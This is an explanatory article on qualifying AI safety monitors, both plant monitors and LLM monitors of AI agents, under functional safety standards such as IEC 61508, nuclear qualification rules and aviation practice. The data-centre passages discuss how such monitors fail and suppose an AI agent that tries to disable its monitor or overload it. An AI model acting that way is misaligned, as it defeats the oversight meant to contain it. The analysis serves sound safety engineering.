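# Whether AI safety monitors can be relied on when they run on general-purpose computers

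## What qualification and safety credit mean, and why AI monitors raise the question

An AI monitor is a component, usually a trained model, that watches a system such as an industrial plant, robot or AI agent and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention when it detects danger. Most AI monitors run on general-purpose infrastructure, meaning commercial chips, operating systems, networks and cloud services designed for ordinary computing rather than safety. Judging how far people can rely on such a monitor falls under functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that detects hazards and acts on them. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a 1998 international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts.

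### Two monitors on ordinary computers

Take first an industrial plant. Thousands of sensor readings flow to the control room, and a neural network on an ordinary industrial computer reads the same stream for signs of an accident. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review, describes machine learning of this sort for following a reactor's state in real time and detecting faults early. Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, tried it on PUR-1, the working research reactor at Purdue University. Their models ran on a workstation in a separate room, outside the reactor's control network, and the workstation collected more than 2,000 parameters at each sampling. They call this the most probable location for such systems in practice. Computing power is one reason: an industrial controller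 inside the control network may have a single 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. (The model that did best at Purdue was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and not a neural network.)

In a data centre, a company might run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by writing code and operating other programs. Another language model, the monitor, reads a record of each agent's actions and scores how suspicious they look. If the score exceeds a threshold, other software holds the action back or alerts a person. The monitor runs on the same kind of servers as the agents, with the same operating system and network.

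In both cases, the monitor depends on a control layer, the software and hardware that restrict or stop a system when a monitor or rule triggers them. In the plant this is a shutdown circuit, and in the data centre it is a permission system. Together, the monitor and control layer may perform a safety function, which IEC 61508 defines as a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO and IEC technical report, reprints this definition. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats every element that the function needs as safety-related, including utilities such as the power supply. By that rule, if an operator relies on the neural network to catch an accident, the industrial computer it runs on is also part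 of the safety system.

### How engineers count risk reduction

The basic measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function fails when something needs it. One divided by the PFD is the risk reduction factor. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university course text, gives the relation between them:

accident rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose a dangerous pressure rise occurs at a plant once every 10 years on average, and the safety function that guards against it fails once in every 100 demands. The accident rate is then 0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or about one accident every 1,000 years. The safety function has a risk reduction factor of 100.

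IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It bases the level on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that are called on less than once a year on average, and on the hourly rate of dangerous failures for functions that are called on more often or run continuously.

| SIL | PFD (on demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous) |
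|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The function in the worked example just reaches the top of SIL 1. Functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less fall below SIL 1, and HSE says they are commonly called "sub-SIL" or "non-SIL". Some industries rule out SIL 4, the highest level, because they think it unrealistic to build and operate, although Lundteigen notes that many railway signalling functions meet it.

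A SIL applies to a particular function, not to a piece of equipment, so the phrase "a SIL 2 computer" is imprecise. Each higher SIL requires a lower PFD and also sets stricter requirements for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools, because a calculated PFD leaves out some kinds of failure.

The plant monitor and the AI monitor probably belong in different columns. A serious plant accident may threaten once in decades, while a company with thousands of agents could see dangerous attempts far more often than once a year. At that frequency, a miss rate that looks low gives much less protection. If one attempt in 100 gets past the monitor and attempts come daily, three or four get past it every year.

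When a monitor only raises an alarm, the person who answers it is also part of the safety function. HSE takes one in ten as the typical chance that an operator of a well-designed system fails to act correctly. If the monitor misses one event in 100, the monitor and operator together fail in about 11 demands out of 100. That gives a risk reduction factor of about nine, which is short of SIL 1, and a better monitor would barely raise it.

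### Qualification and credit

Safety credit is the amount of risk reduction that a safety analysis may count for a component, which can differ from what the component would deliver. Suppose the function in the worked example fails only once in 100 demands, but nobody has the evidence to prove it. For the same equipment, an analyst would estimate one accident in 1,000 years with full credit, one in 100 years with a credit of ten, and one in ten years with no credit. In the last case, the plant's owner would have to find the missing risk reduction somewhere else.

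Qualification is the documented evidence needed to claim safety credit for a component's performance. It shows that the component will do its safety job under the stated conditions, including the worst ones. HSE defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its function "under all stated conditions", within a stated period, when required. By this definition, a monitor that works on ordinary days but fails in an accident has little safety integrity.

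### How safety functions fail

A random hardware failure is a physical fault that arises by chance, at a rate engineers can estimate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, uses the example of a pressure transmitter whose hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 230 years. Technicians test the transmitter once a year. A fault can arise at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2, or 0.0022.

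Systematic failures cannot be calculated this way. They come from an error in the design, the software or the training of a model, and they recur whenever their trigger recurs. IEC 61508 describes such a failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove. If the plant's neural network learned from records with no slow coolant leak in them and therefore classes a slow leak as normal, every copy of it will make that mistake every time, on any computer. A yearly test with familiar faults will not reveal the error. An hourly failure rate means little here, since the chance of failure depends on how often slow leaks happen.

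The usual remedy for random faults is to install spares, but spares help only to the extent that they fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components the analysis counted as independent. An example in the 61508 Association's slides combines three pressure transmitters so that any two can trigger a shutdown. If their faults were independent, the slides' formula would give a PFD of about 0.00002. Under the slides' assumption that one fault in ten affects all three, the PFD is 0.00024, about twelve times higher. More than 90% of that figure comes from the shared faults.

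The same slides extend the example to a complete function with transmitters, logic and valves. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. The factor falls to 295 for the same components when the Association assumes a larger share of common faults in groups of three and yearly tests that miss some defects.

AI monitors can share many dependencies with other safeguards. In the data centre, one faulty operating-system update could disable the monitor and the software that holds actions back at the same time. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes a wider version of the problem, the potential for common-cause failure where operators install an AI system across several reactor sites.

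Much also depends on the safe state, the condition a system enters when its safety function acts or fails. At PUR-1 the trip button can shut the reactor down without a working computer. It cuts the power to the magnets that hold the control rods, the rods go in fully in less than a second, and the reactor's power drops to the residual heat of radioactive decay.

Cutting the power does not make every machine safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking robot falls when it loses power, and the fall is itself a hazard. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only while its control software keeps running. On the robot they studied, the software that receives the stop command runs on a commercial onboard computer without a safety rating, so they make no SIL claim for it.

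An AI agent looks more like the reactor, since it does nothing further once it halts, though a half-finished change to a live system can also do damage. Its developer can therefore have agents halt whenever the monitor's verdict fails to arrive, so that a monitor crash delays work without reducing safety. This does not protect against a wrong verdict.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about AI monitors often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the platform computes correctly, whether it survives an emergency, and whether the model's judgments are correct.

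Correct computation depends on chips, memory, operating systems and software libraries. A processor can crash, which is usually noticeable, or it can return a wrong result that no error check reports, which engineers call silent data corruption. In conventional safety functions, computation contributes very little to the total PFD. In the 61508 Association's example, the logic modules account for less than 0.2 per cent of it, and the valves for about four fifths. But those modules are certified, with documented rates of hidden dangerous faults between 5 and 7 per billion hours. An ordinary server has no such certificate, so even if its true rate were low enough for a modest safety duty, the analyst would have no figure to enter in the calculation.

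Survival means that the monitor keeps working during the emergencies in which it is needed. HSE lists what a safety system may have to withstand: the effects of the hazardous event itself, loss of power, lightning, electromagnetic radiation, flammable or corrosive air, heat, vibration and rodents. Some emergencies affect the monitor's data but leave its hardware intact. When Dahm and colleagues flooded the reactor's network with traffic in a simulated attack, the data became harder to collect and synchronise, so the event that the monitor was meant to recognise also degraded its inputs. They cite a real case from 2003, when a computer worm made a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States inaccessible for five hours.

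Even on flawless hardware in a quiet room, a model can make a wrong judgement and class an accident as normal. Researchers have mostly measured how well models judge, and the scores can be high. Dahm and colleagues report an F1 score of 100 per cent on most tests for their best model. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of real events that the model caught. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports a neural network that caught every tested attack in recorded data from an industrial control system, after 0.6 seconds on average.

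Neither result is a PFD. The Purdue team simulated eight kinds of event across 14 reactor states and assumed that an attacker could not reach the monitor. To support a PFD of 0.01 by testing alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a monitor would have to handle about 300 independent, representative emergencies without a miss. Millions of data points from a handful of events do not meet that requirement. Even if the model judged every event correctly, that would be no evidence that the workstation computes correctly year after year or keeps working in a fire.

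### Why learned models fit the standards badly

Engineers had a similar dispute over programmable controllers, which began to replace the electromechanical relays that had run safety logic until the 1980s. Many specialists doubted that the controllers belonged in safety systems. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was harder to inspect than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, and that anyone could change it too easily. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer these objections. For software, the standard relies largely on a disciplined development process, in which developers write down what the program must do, build it by approved methods, and check the result against the specification.

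A trained model breaks that chain at the start, because its behaviour comes from data and nobody writes a full specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards document records that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some forbid it. It offers a classification instead of rules, and one axis is how the AI is used. A network that can shut the plant down on its own decision is among the most demanding uses. A monitor outside the safety function that only changes how often the safety system has to act is less demanding, and a monitor so well isolated that it cannot affect the function is the least demanding.

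The other axis is how much of the AI the available methods can check. Existing standards suffice for some elements, and extra methods can fill the gap for others. For the rest, the document identifies no adequate method. Parts of a single neural network program can fall into different groups. Engineers can review the C++ libraries that execute the network under existing software rules, but the trained model will more likely need extra methods or have no known adequate method.

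People disagree about how much credit to allow. The strictest position on hardware is that a component gets no credit until it has been qualified for its working environment, by environmental testing among other means. A more permissive position accepts an ordinary commercial product once its buyer has gathered the missing evidence. Many system designers care less about the component, and accept unqualified hardware if the design around it detects its faults or reaches the safe state without its help. Sceptics about AI would give the monitor little or no credit, however well it scores, and rely on simpler equipment to reduce the risk. The opposite view, closest to the practice of companies that run AI agents, is that people should rely on a monitor as far as its measured performance justifies.

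## The view that a safety component must be qualified for its environment

Engineers who hold the strictest view of hardware count a component toward safety only if it has been qualified for its environment. Ten years of good service in a cool control room are no evidence that a computer will work in hot steam. Without a test or other proof for those conditions, the only safe assumption is that the computer will fail when needed. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to count the equipment, and does not predict that unqualified equipment will fail.

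The nuclear industry adopted this rule after trying a looser one. Before 1971, according to a 1982 rulemaking paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an electrical component counted as qualified if it was of high industrial quality. People make much the same argument today for a well-made server from a reputable supplier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 1998) called a lack of qualification a common weakness of plants built to earlier standards.

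Installing spare computers does not solve the problem, because a single accident can disable the main computer and its spares together. For example, steam that enters a room can reach every computer in it.

### How nuclear plants qualify electrical equipment

The American rule is 10 CFR 50.49, *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* (eCFR, text as of July 2026). It covers equipment that must keep working during and after design basis accidents, which are the accidents a plant's designers must plan for. It also covers some post-accident instruments, and non-safety equipment whose failure in accident conditions could prevent a safety system from performing its function. An AI monitor could fall into the last category, for example if a short circuit in its overheated computer could block a shutdown signal.

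Most of the detailed method is in IEC/IEEE 60780-323, a 2016 standard that merged an American text with an international one. The NRC endorsed it in 2023, with some exceptions, because it reflects almost 40 years of experience. *IEEE 323-2003 to IEC/IEEE 6078-323* (White and Konnik, 2017), written by the leaders of the working group, explains what changed.

Qualification begins with an accident profile for the exact place where the equipment stands. Engineers chart the temperature and pressure there over time for the worst accident during or after which the equipment must work. They add humidity, radiation, chemical sprays and, where it could happen, flooding. If a malfunction could change the chemicals in an emergency spray, they must assume the harshest mixture that a single failure in the spray system could produce.

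Next they age the sample, because a cable or circuit board that survives steam when new may crack after decades of warmth. The rule requires the sample to reach the condition it would have at the end of its installed life. Nobody can wait 40 years for a test, so laboratories heat the sample and calculate the speed-up with the Arrhenius equation, which relates the rate of a chemical reaction to temperature:

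acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

Here E is the activation energy of the ageing process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the service and test temperatures in kelvin. With an activation energy of 1 electronvolt, a service temperature of 40 °C and a test temperature of 100 °C, ageing runs about 390 times faster, so 38 days in the oven simulate 40 years of service. The result depends heavily on E. If the true value is 0.8 electronvolts, the same 38 days simulate only about 12 years. Too much heat can also cause damage that would never occur in service. White and Konnik report that the 2016 standard therefore rules out test temperatures that change the physical or chemical character of the material.

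The sample must also receive as much radiation as the equipment would absorb over its installed life plus the worst accident it must survive. 10 CFR 50.49 does not cover earthquakes. NRC covers them in a separate guide and electromagnetic interference in another. Laboratories usually shake the aged sample on a vibrating table before the steam test, so that steam can enter any cracks the shaking opened.

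The equipment then has to do its job in a chamber whose temperature and pressure follow the accident profile. The 2016 standard requires the equipment, including its software, to run as it would in service. For digital devices, the standard also requires test cases that cover response time and accuracy. An AI monitor being tested would therefore have to classify plant events correctly and on time while exposed to the steam.

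Engineers also test beyond the profile by a margin, because production units may be slightly worse than the sample and the laboratory's instruments may be slightly wrong. Earlier American editions of the standard suggested margins of 8 °C above the predicted peak temperature and 10 per cent above the accident radiation dose.

The rule allows equipment to be qualified in four ways: tests on an identical item, tests on a similar item, experience with the same or similar equipment under similar conditions, and analysis backed by partial tests. Very few computers have been through a reactor accident, so such experience is rare. According to White and Konnik, the 2016 standard allows qualification by operating experience alone only for mild environments.

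Once an item passes its test, the plant must keep an auditable file on it for as long as the equipment lasts, and must replace or refurbish it when its qualified life ends, unless new evidence shows that it can last longer. Under the 2016 standard, the file for a programmable device includes its hardware and software versions, and someone must trace and justify every modification. For AI monitors, this could be harder than withstanding the steam. A developer may replace a model, its software libraries and its graphics driver several times a year, and each change could raise doubts about whether the old test still applies.

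#### Where the rule does not reach

The rule has a large exemption for equipment in a mild environment, which it defines as one that never becomes significantly more severe than in normal operation, including expected minor upsets. The workstation at Purdue stood in a separate room, and most plant owners would put an AI monitor in a similar place. Safety-related computers in mild environments have their own NRC guide, Regulatory Guide 1.209, which the agency's reviewers want to update to match the 2023 guide. NRC also ran a research programme on how heat and other environmental stresses make digital safety equipment fail.

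Supporters of strict qualification can answer that a computer room is a mild environment only while its cooling, power and fire protection work, and that an accident could disable these systems. This is a good reason to examine the room, but it does not show that every monitor needs a steam test.

The argument from heat and radiation is even weaker in a data centre, because an AI agent that misuses its permissions is not expected to expose the monitor to either. The worst condition there may be an agent that tries to disable the monitor, or so much activity that the monitor is overloaded. The principle of testing under the worst stated conditions still applies, but the nuclear test programme would be the wrong test.

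The NRC once allowed unqualified equipment temporarily. For licences granted between February 1983 and November 1985, an applicant could start operating before finishing qualification if an analysis showed that the plant was safe in the meantime. The applicant could cite other equipment that would do the same job, partial test data, or limits on how people used the item. The applicant could also argue that the equipment would finish its work before the accident environment reached it, provided that its later failure would not harm a safety function or mislead the operator. An early-warning monitor could meet that last condition if it raised its alarm before the heat arrived and then visibly stopped working, but not if its damaged computer kept displaying "normal".

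### What aviation requires of software and chips

Aircraft equipment also goes through environmental tests, under the standard DO-160. But a computer can pass them all and still run a bad program or give a correct answer too late. Aviation has separate standards for these failures, which add a second kind of qualification to the strict view.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more serious. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, must meet 26. Developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link all code back to a requirement.

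At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the instruction "shut down if the pressure is high and the valve is closed", one pair of tests changes only the pressure and another changes only the valve, and the outcome must differ between the two tests in each pair.

A neural network can pass such a test without anyone learning much about it. Its code is mostly multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every input, so a few examples exercise nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a written requirement.

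DO-254 covers electronic hardware that is too complex to test exhaustively, so it relies on evidence of how the designers specified, built and checked the device. Makers of commercial processors rarely disclose that evidence to buyers, so aircraft developers instead use published lists of known faults, service history and tests within a declared range of use. This works best for a chip that stays in production for many years and goes into many products unchanged, but graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, change every year or two.

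Timing causes the most trouble. AMC 20-193, which the European aviation regulator published in 2022 and its American counterpart matched in 2024, gives guidance on processors with several cores, each running its own program. The cores share memory and internal connections, so one program can slow another down. Suppose a safety check takes 20 milliseconds when it has the chip to itself and must finish within 50. If the other cores saturate the memory, the check may take 60 milliseconds and miss its deadline, even though nothing has broken and the answer is right.

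The guidance requires applicants to find these interference channels, remove them or limit their effect, and verify that each program meets its deadline while the others run. This is demanding even for a processor with four cores. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that share caches and memory, and the maker's hardware and closed driver software schedule their work. Because the details of this scheduling are secret, an applicant can hardly list the interference channels. Running times also vary because the GPU's clock slows as the chip heats up. A language model takes longer to run as the length of the text it processes and generates grows, and on a cloud service, other customers' work may share parts of the same machine.

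This view still allows for general-purpose computers. Cockpit displays have used graphics chips for years, and their developers can check the critical symbols on the screen against the original data. Such a check is much harder to build for a monitor's classification of a plant as safe.

Unlike the steam test, the timing argument applies to data centres, though its strength depends on the control layer. A late verdict is as bad as a miss if an agent's command runs while the monitor is still checking it, but only causes a delay if the control layer holds the command until the verdict arrives.

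### Runtime assurance and the order of trust

Aviation engineers have a way to use a component that cannot meet these standards. In runtime assurance, an untrusted controller steers the aircraft while a simpler, more trusted monitor checks it, and a backup controller takes over when the monitor detects that a safe recovery will soon be impossible. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed an early form called Simplex in the 1990s, and the standards body ASTM later published a practice for runtime assurance, F3269. American F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground, in which the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a tight turn.

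The decision rule can be exact. Engineers first work out the recoverable set, which is all the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. At each check, the monitor calculates every state the aircraft could reach before the next check if the untrusted controller stayed in charge. The controller carries on unless any of those states lies outside the recoverable set, in which case the backup takes over.

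Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second. The backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half second, and the drone covers 5 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at any check when the drone is less than 15 metres from the wall. The untrusted controller can be a neural network of any size, because the calculation doesn't depend on its reasoning.

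In this design the controller needs no safety credit:

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the monitor, the switch or the backup fails

If the controller gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, an accident happens about once in a million hours. Making either one ten times more reliable would make accidents ten times rarer. Engineers put their effort into the protection because it is small enough to verify.

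This design reserves the monitor's role for a component that is easy to verify, but using an AI monitor on an unqualified platform can put a hard-to-verify component in that role. When an AI model watches an AI agent and both run on ordinary servers, neither has the evidence required of a monitor. An error by the monitor removes the protection that keeps the controller's errors from causing harm.

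Whether the reversal occurs depends on what else the owner changes. If a plant keeps its qualified shutdown system and adds a neural network that can request a shutdown but never prevent one, the simple equipment can still shut the plant down regardless of what the network does. The reversal occurs if the owner relies on the network and relaxes something else, for instance by testing the shutdown valves less often, or if the network can block or delay the simpler equipment.

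Even a monitor that can only request a stop does no harm only where stopping is safe.

### A certified chain that ends at an unrated computer

Ding and colleagues at Siemens show how the strict view applies to a machine that cannot always stop safely. In their August 2026 study, a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, carried small cubes between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the 3 by 1.5 metre work area, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, guarded the open side.

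The protection outside the robot consists entirely of certified parts. The light curtain or an emergency-stop button signals a safety controller, which sends a stop command over a wireless link designed for safety messages. A program on the robot's onboard Linux computer receives it and commands the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

For comparison, they took the failure rates from a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, in which two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power. The rates follow the method of IEC 62061, a machinery version of IEC 61508.

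| Part of the chain | In the conventional example | Dangerous failures per hour | In the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified parts, rate not yet calculated |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its inputs and outputs | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified parts, rate not yet calculated |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | Command reception and balancing software, no rate available |
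| Total | | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | No total available |

The conventional total is within SIL 3 and amounts to about one dangerous failure in 9,200 years of operation. Because the total is a sum, the humanoid cell has no total if a single term is missing, however good its other parts are. The certified figures also vary somewhat with the standard used. The same two contactors have a figure of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ under ISO 13849-1, the other main machinery standard, which is about five times better.

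Putting the contactors back would create a hazard, because a walking robot falls when they cut its power. Even a stop command can be dangerous if the robot stops too abruptly. When one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so the time it needs to stop depends on when the command arrives.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, including up to one second for the robot to come to rest. Their sum appears to use the measured wireless delay of at most 39 milliseconds. However, the link may take up to 192 milliseconds before its watchdog timer forces a stop, and using that figure instead raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and about 2 metres in 1.3 seconds, and both distances are longer than the shorter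 side of the work area.

The team also cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but they show only that the chance of failure is below about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The robot also had its own monitor, which used LiDAR (distance measurement with laser pulses) to stop it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues kept this monitor running but left it out of the safety argument, because nobody had established how reliable it was, how many of its faults its self-checks would catch, or whether it was independent of the rest of the robot. They treat a learned monitor from related research similarly. That monitor predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop and intervenes before this becomes impossible. They accept that it could lower the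 risk, but say that its data-driven confidence is no substitute for a certifiable failure rate.

Siemens sells safety controllers, so the authors have an interest in the parts of the chain that passed. Their conclusion is still modest, because they decline to claim a SIL for their complete system. The study shows that a lack of evidence for one component, here the onboard computer, can leave a whole safety function without a SIL. It does not show that the computer is unreliable.

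### What reviewers found missing in the nuclear rules

*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study funded by the US Department of Energy, found that US nuclear rules did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. It concluded that AI must still meet the existing requirements for a plant's instrumentation and control systems, because it has to run on a digital platform. At the time, the researchers knew of no AI being used for safety-related work at nuclear plants.

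The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, did a more detailed search on the NRC's behalf. The institute found 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight groups, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Most of the conflicts come from guides written on the assumption that a person will carry out a test, take a reading or write a report. The institute considered the guides on safety software adequate for AI, though they might need a supplement.

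One of the gaps concerns the environment. Some guides explain how to keep a control room fit for people in an accident, with clean air, enough oxygen and little radiation. Those measures generally protect the equipment in the room too. The institute suggested that if AI ran a plant without people, the guides might have to focus on protecting the equipment instead. A monitor in a staffed control room therefore benefits from protection meant for the operators, and could lose it in a plant designed to run unattended.

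The institute also said that a fail-safe AI system should detect inputs that differ greatly from the data its developers used, detect abnormal outputs, and keep errors from spreading. An environmental test covers none of this. White and Konnik note that the 2016 standard expressly leaves out quality assurance and the design of digital systems. On the strict view, environmental qualification is therefore necessary but not sufficient for credit.

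It is not clear that the NRC has closed these gaps. Its AI page, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (the new official term for AI, from an executive order of September 2026), lists a steering committee, a public workshop and a strategic plan among the agency's achievements, but mentions no method for qualifying an AI safety component.

#### Pressure on the rules themselves

Some safety engineers worry more that governments will weaken the existing rules. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the AI industry's demand for electricity is driving a dangerous relaxation of nuclear regulation. They criticise a May 2025 executive order that gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, whether or not the design has a safety record. They also oppose using language models to write licensing documents.

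They write about regulation and paperwork and do not assess AI monitors, but two of their arguments apply to monitors. The first is that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it, and the documents only record that understanding. By the same reasoning, a long qualification file is worth little if nobody at the plant can explain why the monitor would work. The second argument is about traceability. Nuclear developers have to track and document everything that goes into a system, but the makers of commercial AI models rarely reveal all the data and labour behind them. A plant that adapted such a model as a monitor could not complete the required record.

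Guerra and Khlaaf's numerical argument is weaker. They contrast the 95 to 99 per cent reliability that they say nuclear systems need with an OpenAI test in which two language models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. The test used 2024 models and questions chosen for their difficulty, and recalling obscure facts is a different task from recognising a coolant leak. The reliability figure is also low by the standards of functional safety, because a function that works in 95 to 99 per cent of demands reduces risk by a factor of 20 to 100, which meets only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

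Later events have supported part of their warning. The May 2025 order also required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the NRC says the final rules are due within 18 months of the order, by November 2026. In July 2026 the agency proposed deleting the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which Guerra and Khlaaf had defended. The specific dose limits would stay, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). A second proposal combines 17 measures, and Power Magazine reports that some concern quality assurance and risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. The qualification rule itself was still in force in the eCFR's July 2026 text and was last amended in 2015.

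### Whether the view shuts out useful monitors

Critics object that strict qualification excludes the monitors that would catch the most problems. If no qualified chip can run a large model, an owner has to choose between a capable monitor that does not count as a safety component and a qualified one that misses more.

This is less true of chips than it was. Nvidia, for example, develops its Orin and Thor processors for cars under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle adaptation of IEC 61508, and Thor can run language models with several billion parameters. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 7 GB, which fits in such a computer's memory. The objection still holds for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB and has to be spread over several data-centre accelerators, which makers do not generally offer with a comparable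 safety certificate.

The evidence used to qualify a car chip is also limited. It covers the heat and vibration of a car, not the steam and radiation of a reactor accident. It covers the processor and perhaps its system software, but not the judgement of any model a buyer loads onto it.

Many plant monitors need no such chip. An ordinary processor can run the random forest that did best at Purdue, and engineers can put an upper limit on the number of steps it takes. The obstacle for such a monitor is the cost of gathering the evidence.

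The objection also confuses whether a monitor can be credited with whether it can be used. The LiDAR stop on the Siemens robot received no credit but still worked. An owner can likewise use any monitor without claiming credit for it, as long as it cannot interfere with the qualified equipment, and people nearby get whatever protection it provides.

Refusing credit to an unqualified monitor can still lead to more accidents. Suppose the monitor would cut accidents to a fifth of their current number, and a qualified upgrade at the same price would cut them to half. An analyst who gives the monitor zero credit will recommend the upgrade, and the plant will have more accidents than it would have had with the monitor. Zero is a cautious figure, but it can be a poor estimate of the monitor's effect. Defenders of the strict rule can reply that nobody knows how much the monitor would reduce accidents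 without the evidence the rule demands.

Under 10 CFR 50.69, an American nuclear plant can drop nearly all the special requirements for a safety-related component if a risk analysis finds that the component matters little to safety. That helps with a monitor in a minor role, but not with one that an owner wants to rely on heavily. An owner who wants to run a heavily relied-on monitor on an ordinary commercial computer can try to collect the missing evidence after buying the computer, a process that the nuclear industry calls commercial-grade dedication.

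## The view that existing products can be qualified by later evidence

Supporters of commercial-grade dedication agree with the strictest engineers that a product shouldn't be relied on for safety without evidence, but they disagree about when that evidence must be produced and by whom. They argue that a manufacturer unfamiliar with nuclear rules may still make a good computer, and that a careful buyer can find out whether it did.

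Whether later evidence can qualify existing products matters a lot for AI monitors, because few makers of servers, operating systems or models follow a safety standard. If it cannot, most monitors will never receive safety credit on the computers they run on now.

### How a nuclear plant accepts a commercial product

Suppliers of safety-related parts to American nuclear plants normally follow the NRC's quality assurance rules, known as Appendix B. A dedicated commercial-grade item counts as equivalent to a part made under those rules. NRC inspectors check the dedication process using the agency's 2023 procedure, *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*.

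Engineers at the buyer, or at a specialist company working for it, first work out what safety function the item has to perform, under which conditions, and how it could fail. They then choose the critical characteristics, the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the item will perform that function. For the computer that runs a plant monitor, these might include the range of supply voltages it tolerates, how long it takes to produce a result, and what it does when its memory fails.

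The engineers can verify each characteristic in four ways:

- They test and inspect the item after delivery.
- They survey the supplier, which means auditing the controls it applies to that characteristic.
- They watch the work at the factory, which suits properties that nobody can check once the item is finished.
- They examine the performance record of the item or its supplier.

The NRC requires buyers to combine a good performance record with another method, and industry-wide data must apply directly to the characteristic and the intended safety use. A survey is not enough if the supplier has no documented quality programme, and a buyer cannot rely only on a matching part number and a certificate. Evidence that thousands of companies use a server would therefore be a useful start to a dedication file, but far from enough to complete it.

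Software makes the job harder because a test can show that a computer delivers its verdict within two seconds, but not that its program is free of rare faults. In 1996 EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, published a guideline that added dependability to the two existing types of critical characteristic, physical and performance. To verify dependability, a team reviews how the supplier developed the hardware and software, how the device detects its own faults, and how it has performed in service.

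The usual difficulty with off-the-shelf software is showing that the supplier's development process was good enough. In his talk *Dedication of Digital COT Components for Use in U.S. Nuclear Industry*, Arndt (2019), then at the NRC, listed access to detailed design documents among the challenges. Open-source software removes only part of this obstacle. Anyone can read the code of Linux, the operating system on most servers, but its developers never wrote a requirements document.

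#### Certificates as part of the evidence

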